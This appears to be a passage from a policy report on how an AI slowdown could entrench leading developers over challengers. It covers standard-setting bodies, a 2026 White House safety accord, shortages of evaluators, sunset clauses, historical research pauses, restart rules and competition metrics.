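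Appeals failed in both the boiler and the conduit cases. Hydrolevel's complaint went to people who had a stake in rejecting it, and the fire association's board considered only whether anyone had broken the rules. An appeal is useful to C only if whoever hears it has no commercial interest, can consider the substance, and decides quickly.

Disclosure of interests wouldn't have been enough to protect Hydrolevel either. People knew who employed James, but he concealed his part in writing the question. Hardin's interest was less obvious, since he was an executive at an insurer controlled by a conglomerate that bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. Disclosure therefore needs to cover parent companies and investors, which matters in AI because cloud providers own shares in developers. Anyone with an interest in a decision should also have to stay out of it.

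Patents are another difficulty, because once a standard requires a technique, the owner of a patent on it can charge far more than the technique was worth before. Standards bodies therefore ask members to disclose relevant patents and license them on "reasonable" terms. This helps, but "reasonable" is vague. Motorola asked Microsoft for royalties on video and wireless patents that would have come to more than $4 billion a year, and in 2013 a federal judge set them at about $1.8 million. A small AI developer could not afford to litigate as Microsoft did. An AI standard that requires a patented method should therefore state the royalty, or at least a maximum, before anyone has to comply.

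A standard's wording can matter as much as who votes on it. The boiler code required a device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to a certain level, and Hardin used this in his answer to rule against a design feature. If the code had required only that the boiler stay safe, Hydrolevel would have had a chance to prove its case with a test. Similarly, an AI standard should limit how often a model may help a user build a weapon and let developers choose how to stay within that limit. If it requires the monitoring system that A uses, C has to copy that system even if C's own works better. However, nobody can yet measure some risks well enough for this approach, and a regulator may have to prescribe methods for those risks for a while.

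### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026, is the most prominent American attempt so far at common safety standards for frontier developers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea grew out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. They were sitting next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then sent around a draft before a lunch at the White House. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it, and some of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

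Trump signed, as did Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The executives who signed came from five frontier developers and the main supplier of their chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks of any company training or deploying frontier models:

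- internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

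The accord sets no penalties and no timetable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also doesn't limit the pace of development, which is unsurprising given that Zuckerberg had opposed a slowdown. The companies that signed it already followed several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

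None of this harms C much yet. The clause that matters more to challengers commits the companies to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, and another says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress does so, C will have to meet standards that its competitors wrote at meetings it didn't attend. Even the present outline would be hard to follow for a startup, which may have no independent directors to form a committee and too few staff for a second team to check the first. A law could let small developers share an outside reviewer who does the work of both the committee and the second team, while holding their models to the same standards.

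Government involvement alone doesn't ensure a balance of interests among those who set the standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it. It also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation is a good reason to publish the board members' interests and reserve seats for challengers, customers and independent scientists, though it doesn't mean that donors will pick the board.

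In the signatories' defense, Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and someone has to write a first draft. Frontier developers also know more than anyone else about how their models fail. A regulator should seek their evidence without giving them a vote on the standards.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the European bodies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes safety practices and helps members exchange information about threats, has a similar membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It was set up for companies that build frontier models, so a challenger qualifies only after it has largely caught up. That restriction makes sense for sharing sensitive warnings, but it makes the forum a poor place to write rules for companies outside it.

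Deutscher describes another private effort, an audit standard called AIUC-1 that a startup released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American corporations. Most of those corporations buy AI, so customers had more say in it than in the accord. But the startup also sells insurance for AI systems, so it gains if buyers come to expect its certificate. C would do better if it could choose among several recognized standards.

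Europe has a more formal system, in which JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. National standards bodies make up the committee and send experts to it, and most of those experts' employers pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of business lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies, while about 9% represented civil society. A company with a large standards department can send people to every meeting, but C probably can't spare an engineer for even one. The committee also missed its original deadline of April 2025, and a slowdown that waited for such standards might end before they appeared.

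JTC 21's standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI. The rules for the most capable general models rest on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the work and draft the code, and nearly 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts. This is closer to the right division of labor, because companies supplied evidence and outsiders did the writing. Participation was still unequal, because the large developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups complained that they had no comparable access. Meta refused to sign the finished code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that the developers did not get everything they wanted.

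A slowdown law could copy the European drafting method with two changes. It should require a public record of every meeting with a developer, and it should provide pay for small developers and independent researchers for the time they spend on the drafts. The regulator would adopt the final text itself and publish answers to objections, so the text could be challenged in court as an ordinary government rule.

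### The shortage of evaluators

Even a fair standard can hold C back if nobody is free to test its model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would report incidents and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. He gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. Embedding evaluators is much better than a short test before release, but it takes far more of their time, since a team that works inside A all year can't test C's model.

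The people who can do this work could also earn far more elsewhere. Karpf reports seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. As of 2025, METR said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which partly answers the criticism about independence. But it still needs the companies' permission for access, and a nonprofit that depends on access to the largest developers has a reason to serve them first.

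A shortage of safety inspectors can favor established companies, as Europe's rules for medical devices show. From May 2021, an EU law required manufacturers to obtain new safety certificates from approved private inspectors, but there were too few inspectors. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. In 2023 the EU gave companies with older certified devices until 2027 or 2028 to get the new certificate, because hospitals would otherwise have run short of devices. Newcomers had no old certificate to extend, so they had to wait for a new one. A slowdown in AI would give established developers the same advantage if it let them keep selling existing models while newcomers waited for their first test.

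The European AI code handles a shortage of evaluators differently. It requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models but generally excuses a developer that has searched properly and found nobody qualified. This keeps the shortage from blocking C, but the riskiest models may go without outside testing when it is most needed, and A could use the exemption too.

### Four ways to shorten the wait

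Suppose 100 people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. A hosts 60 of them and B hosts 30, leaving 10. A proper assessment of C's 90-point model takes 60 person-months, which would cost $2 million at $400,000 a year per evaluator.

| Measure | Evaluators free for C | C's wait | C's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 months | $2 million |
| Public money pays for C's assessment | 10 | 6 months | Nothing |
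| A regulator assigns evaluators by risk | 40 | 6 weeks | $2 million |
| Accreditation adds 20 evaluators | 30 | 2 months, once they are trained | $2 million |
| Fees scaled to revenue | 10 | 6 months | Nothing |

The wait hurts C much more than the bill does. If C can't train its next model until the assessment is over, a six-month wait means it loses 24 points of progress at its usual pace. Public funding and scaled fees don't shorten the wait at first, because they change who pays without adding assessors.

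Public funding is more useful if the government hires evaluators itself, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute. Public employees don't depend on A for contracts, and a minister can require them to serve small developers. But the government would have to pay far more than its usual salaries to keep them, and if it recruits from the same 100 people, it mostly moves the shortage from one employer to another.

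Assigning evaluators by risk is the quickest remedy and the best for safety. C's model, at 90 points, is more dangerous than B's, at 76, so C moves ahead of B in the table and B lends its team for six weeks. If C's model were still at 52 points, C would go last. That would be harmless only if the law let developers below the coverage threshold continue without an assessment, which it should. The regulator must judge risk from the model alone, because a rule that counted users would always put A first.

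Accreditation increases the supply of evaluators, but it takes time, and a developer that can choose its evaluator may choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory picked and paid its own auditor, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, and factory emissions are easier to measure than an AI model's intentions, but the result still bears directly on Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators. A and C shouldn't be able to choose their own evaluators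 or pay them directly.

Fees scaled to revenue could supply the common fund, with A paying nearly all of it, as in the earlier shared safety filter example. A fund of $100 million a year would pay 250 evaluators $400,000 each, which is what Anthropic reportedly offers beginners. American drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and small companies can get the fee waived on their first application. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Critics say the fees have made the agency too eager to please the industry, so an AI regulator's budget shouldn't depend on how many models it approves.

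These measures work better together. A regulator could collect the fees, accredit evaluators, assign them by risk and move them between developers every year or so. Rotation would also help because evaluators who have only worked inside A may come to treat A's way of doing things as the standard and mark C down for being different. But a new team needs months to learn how a company works, so perhaps a third of each team should change at a time.

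The law could also give A a reason to help shorten the queue. If any developer had waited more than 60 days for an assessment, the regulator would stop approving new models from the leaders until it had cleared the backlog. A would then gain by releasing some of its evaluators or helping to train new ones. C might try to block A by submitting half-finished models, so the 60 days should start only when the regulator accepts an application as complete.

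## Setting reviews and an end date

The order in which developers are tested for safety would matter most when a slowdown ends, because the first to pass can restart first. Even if a law is fair to challengers for two years, they can end up further behind if the leading developers are tested first.

Lawmakers have four main ways to end limits on frontier AI development. They can fix a date, tie the end to stated safety conditions, loosen the limits in steps, or let the limits lapse every year or two unless the legislature votes to keep them. A fixed date and a recurring vote are both sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it, but lawmakers who choose a recurring vote plan to reconsider the rule rather than to end it.

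| Ending | How a company could abuse it | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | A waits it out, doing little safety work and preparing its next training run | The limits stay on any developer that hasn't done the required work |
| Safety conditions | A helps to write conditions that only A can meet | Independent drafters, and shared access to any technique the conditions require |
| Stepwise loosening | A lobbies for steps that suit its own next model | A published schedule that frees the least dangerous work first |
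| Fresh vote | Whoever profits from the slowdown lobbies for renewal | A separate recorded vote, after a public report on competition |

A loses little by waiting for a temporary law to expire. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that opponents of a short-lived law have little reason to fight for its repeal, because blocking its renewal is easier. Waiting is riskier for C, because its investors' money may run out before the law expires.

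If the slowdown instead ends only when certain conditions are met, it may never end. The public statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. A company content with its lead could prolong such a ban by continuing to dispute that superintelligence can be built safely.

### The 1974 pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments. *Trust in Science* describes two kinds, adding genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying DNA and joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal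 viruses. The pause was voluntary, but every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

As the next step, the letter called for an international conference to assess the hazards. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they decided that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They didn't wait for proof that the work was safe. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment. P1 required ordinary good practice, P3 required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, and P4 added airlocks and showers.

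A laboratory with standard equipment could therefore resume the least risky experiments first, while the riskiest work went to institutions that could afford special rooms. The people at the Asilomar meeting also influenced who faced the tightest rules. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA). Falkow thought virologists had dominated the discussions and complained that "the most stringent prohibitions" fell on people who worked with microorganisms.

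The established laboratories still lost the subsequent race to make human insulin in bacteria. Harvard's team had to take its human-gene work to a British military laboratory with P4 rooms. Genentech had twelve employees when it entered the race, according to its own *Cloning Insulin*, and *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) describes it as having no income, much like C. Genentech won in 1978 with a gene chemists built from scratch, which the guidelines treated more leniently than a gene taken from human cells. The NIH also had little hold over privately funded companies, since its main sanction was to withhold grants.

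This is encouraging for challengers, but Genentech was a new company and not really an outsider, because its co-founder, Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the basic technique. It also benefited from gaps in the rules that lawmakers wouldn't want to copy for dangerous AI models. Competition also put pressure on the rules elsewhere. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work after the NIH certified another plasmid in April.

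The pause also didn't prevent people from preparing to profit. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford both signed the 1974 letter, and that November Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Yi explains that the filing deadline was close, so the pause probably didn't prompt the application. Stanford eventually licensed the patent to hundreds of companies, which limited the harm to newcomers. An AI developer that patented a required safety method during a pause might not license it as widely.

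The NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research after a few years without accidents. Loosening the rules in steps suited that field because scientists could learn something about the riskier experiments from cheap, low-risk ones. It would suit AI less well if researchers can learn little from weak models about how strong ones behave.

### The 2014 pause in virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such gain-of-function work to pause voluntarily. The dispute over this work went back to 2011, when Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam had each made bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The pause initially covered about 20 projects, and officials later exempted roughly half of them.

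Officials set no end date for the pause. In January 2017 the White House announced that agencies could lift it once they had adopted a suitable process for reviewing such experiments. The NIH lifted it that December, when its parent department adopted one. Nobody had to show that the experiments had become safer since 2014.

The first two projects approved under the new process were Kawaoka's and Fouchier's. The reviewers did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them from Science magazine in February 2019. The reviewers may have been fair, since both men had the expertise, the secure laboratories and projects waiting to resume. A would have the same advantages over C at the end of an AI pause, and if only A's application is ready, even a fair reviewer will approve A first.

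Neither scientific pause had a deadline, and both ended when experts agreed on rules for the work. Asilomar took seven months and the virus review took more than three years. C's investors would probably have given up long before the virus review ended.

### How often temporary laws lapse

Sunset clauses are supposed to prevent such delays, but the evidence on whether they do varies with what researchers count. By 1982, 36 American states had laws that closed agencies unless the legislature renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011). By 1990, 12 of those states had stopped using them, partly because of the cost of reviews and lobbying by vested interests. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that states closed about 13% of the agencies they reviewed between 1976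 and 1989.

Later figures are similar. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 reviews in 11 states, after which 104 of the boards or laws (21%) lapsed. Ohio accounts for most of the lapses because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share is about 11%. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977, after which the state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and merged or transferred the work of another 54.

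By contrast, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* that most of the temporary laws he studied in the Israeli parliament did expire. The difference may be that an agency has staff and clients who will fight for its renewal, while a temporary law may deal with a need that has passed.

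Supporters and opponents of a slowdown would both be determined, so none of these rates predicts whether it would be renewed. In the American cases that Gersen discusses, Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004 but renewed most of the expiring antiterrorism powers in the Patriot Act in 2006. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) concludes that sunset clauses often fail to stop emergency measures from continuing.

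Businesses have been good at getting temporary tax breaks renewed. Congress renewed the tax credit for research 16 times after 1981 before making it permanent in 2015, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders*. The same law revived all 52 tax provisions that had expired at the end of 2014, so a legislator who disliked one had to vote against all of them. Gersen adds that temporary laws give politicians a recurring chance to extract favors from the companies affected; A can afford that every two years, but C can't.

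The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* recommends requiring an active vote for every renewal and forbidding automatic extensions. It draws on a study that associates sunset laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That figure is implausibly large, and the institute says the average effect shrinks under stricter comparisons. The advice is still sensible, because it makes people who want to continue a rule defend it in public.

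### Combining the endings

A reasonable design would end the limits on pace after two years, let the regulator loosen them in steps before then, and allow renewal only by a separate vote. Six months before the vote, the regulator would publish its evidence on safety and competition.

A deadlocked legislature could still let the limits lapse while the danger remained. To reduce that risk, only the limits on pace should expire. Safety tests and the antitrust conditions would continue on their own timetable. If a vote failed, A could then train a stronger model, but it could not release the model untested or buy C.

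The law also needs to keep developers from simply waiting for the fixed end date. A court extended the Microsoft decree because the company hadn't finished its documentation, and a slowdown law could likewise keep the limits on any leading developer that had neglected its safety work. The law should let C finish late without penalty if the delay was the regulator's fault.

Safety conditions can apply to each developer or to the whole field, and the choice strongly affects competition. If each developer may resume when its own safeguards are good enough, A will probably resume first. If everyone may resume once somebody has shown that a safeguard works and made it available, C doesn't have to repeat the research. Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing would be better for challengers if it included such sharing, though that would weaken A's incentive to do the research, as compulsory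 licensing would.

### The restart problem

A pause on training doesn't stop A from buying chips. Suppose A doubles its fleet to 200 units during a year's freeze while C, with nothing new to show investors, stays at 5. A's compute advantage grows from 20:1 to 40:1. A would have bought many of these chips anyway, so the pause doesn't cause the whole change. But without the pause, A would have used them gradually, and C could have copied the results as they appeared.

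The AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause a very fast jump in capability when an international agreement dissolves. Chips, stored training data and untested ideas accumulate while the agreement holds, and all of them become usable on the same day, although the computing time lost while chips sat idle is not recovered.

The group's remedy, from its AI 2040 plan, is "mutually assured compute destruction". The parties would lose their compute if the agreement collapsed, so none could gain by breaking it. The group thinks this matters less for a domestic slowdown. One reason is that a government can fine or close a company that cheats, but can't do that to another country. Destruction also wouldn't help challengers much. Destroying half of every fleet would leave A with 100 units and C with 2.5, still a ratio of 40 to 1, and A has the revenue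 to rebuild.

Three milder remedies are a common start date, limits on stockpiling and a gradual restart. The rough formula used to compare research limits gives an idea of their effects. If A still uses 64% of its compute for research, doubling its fleet raises its pace from 4 points a month to about 5.5. The table starts at the end of a year-long freeze, with A at 100 and C at 52, and shows their positions a year after A restarts.

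| Restart rule | A | C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restarts at once, C six months later when its tests are done | 166 | 76 | 90 |
| Common start date | 166 | 100 | 66 |
| Common start date, with A's research compute held at its level before the pause | 148 | 100 | 48 |
| Common start date, with at most 16 units of research each for six months, then 64 | 137 | 100 | 37 |

A common start date saves C 24 points but does nothing about A's new chips. The law could bar all leading developers from restarting until the regulator has decided every application received by a deadline. A refusal would count as a decision, so C couldn't hold up A by submitting a hopeless application. The drawback is that several large training runs would begin at once, when evaluators were busiest.

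Limits on stockpiling work better if they restrict how A uses its chips rather than how many it buys. A's customers need some of the new machines, and a rule that let every fleet grow by 20% would allow A another 20 units and C only one. Capping A's research compute at its old level avoids both problems and stops A from moving old chips to research while the new ones serve customers. The cap can't remove the data and ideas that A has stored.

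The gradual restart is best for challengers because the ceiling is the same number of units for everyone, and C is already below it. If each developer could use a quarter of its research compute for six months and half for the next six, the gap would grow to 59 points. Raising the ceiling in steps also lets the regulator test each new model before allowing a larger run, which makes a sudden jump less likely. But the larger developers would still have their extra chips when the ceiling lifted, so C would have to use the year to raise money and buy its own. A gradual restart with a common start date therefore looks best, provided that the last step also has a date.

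### What to monitor

The regulator should start collecting figures at least six months before the slowdown begins, or nobody will be able to tell the slowdown's effects from trends that were already under way. It should also publish a forecast of how each figure would change without the slowdown. The triggers below are only examples, but a law needs some numbers, or companies will argue over every change.

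| Measure | How to collect it | What would trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Months behind the leader | The time since A first reached the score that B or C has now, counting unreleased models | A gap three months longer than forecast |
| New entrants | Developers that begin or abandon a large training run, plus a survey of investors | No entrant in a year, or the loss of a challenger |
| Prices | The price of using a model of fixed capability, such as 76 points | No fall in six months while the cost of computing falls, or sales below cost |
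| Concentration of compute | Each developer's share of the compute in use, whether owned or rented | A rise of 5 percentage points in the leader's share |

The gap needs to be measured in points as well as months, because halving every developer's pace lengthens the gap in months but doesn't change it in points. The survey of investors is included because the other figures don't count companies that were never founded. Prices are the hardest to interpret, because a steady price may mean that A faces too little competition, while a steep fall may mean that A is using compute freed by the slowdown to drive B out of the market.

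Regulators will be tempted to measure the concentration of compute with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares used in the GDPR study. A, B and C hold 80%, 16% and 4% of their combined 125 units, so the index is 6,400 + 256 + 16 = 6,672. If the shares changed to 75%, 15% and 10%, it would fall to 5,625 + 225 + 100 = 5,950. If A doubled its fleet and B and C kept theirs the same size, it would rise to about 7,985.

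The fall to 5,950 may be good news, but C could have reached 10% by renting machines to serve customers while its research fell further behind. It could also have given A shares in exchange for chips, in which case A partly controls a company that the index counts as a competitor.

The index also barely reflects what happens to small challengers, because A's share alone contributes 6,400 of the original 6,672 points. The index would rise by only 128, to 6,800, whether C closed and B took over its machines or B and C merged to compete with A more effectively. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, agencies presume harm when a merger in a market this concentrated adds more than 100 points, so the guidelines would count against a merger that might be the challengers' best chance.

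For these reasons, a change in any one measure should start an investigation, not automatically end the slowdown. An automatic end would give any company that wanted one a reason to cause the change itself, for example by buying enough chips to raise its share by 5 points. The FTC would be a better investigator than the safety regulator, which has an interest in finding that its own rules work. The FTC could have 90 days to report, and the safety regulator would then have to change the limits, increase the challengers' allowances or publish its reasons for doing neither.
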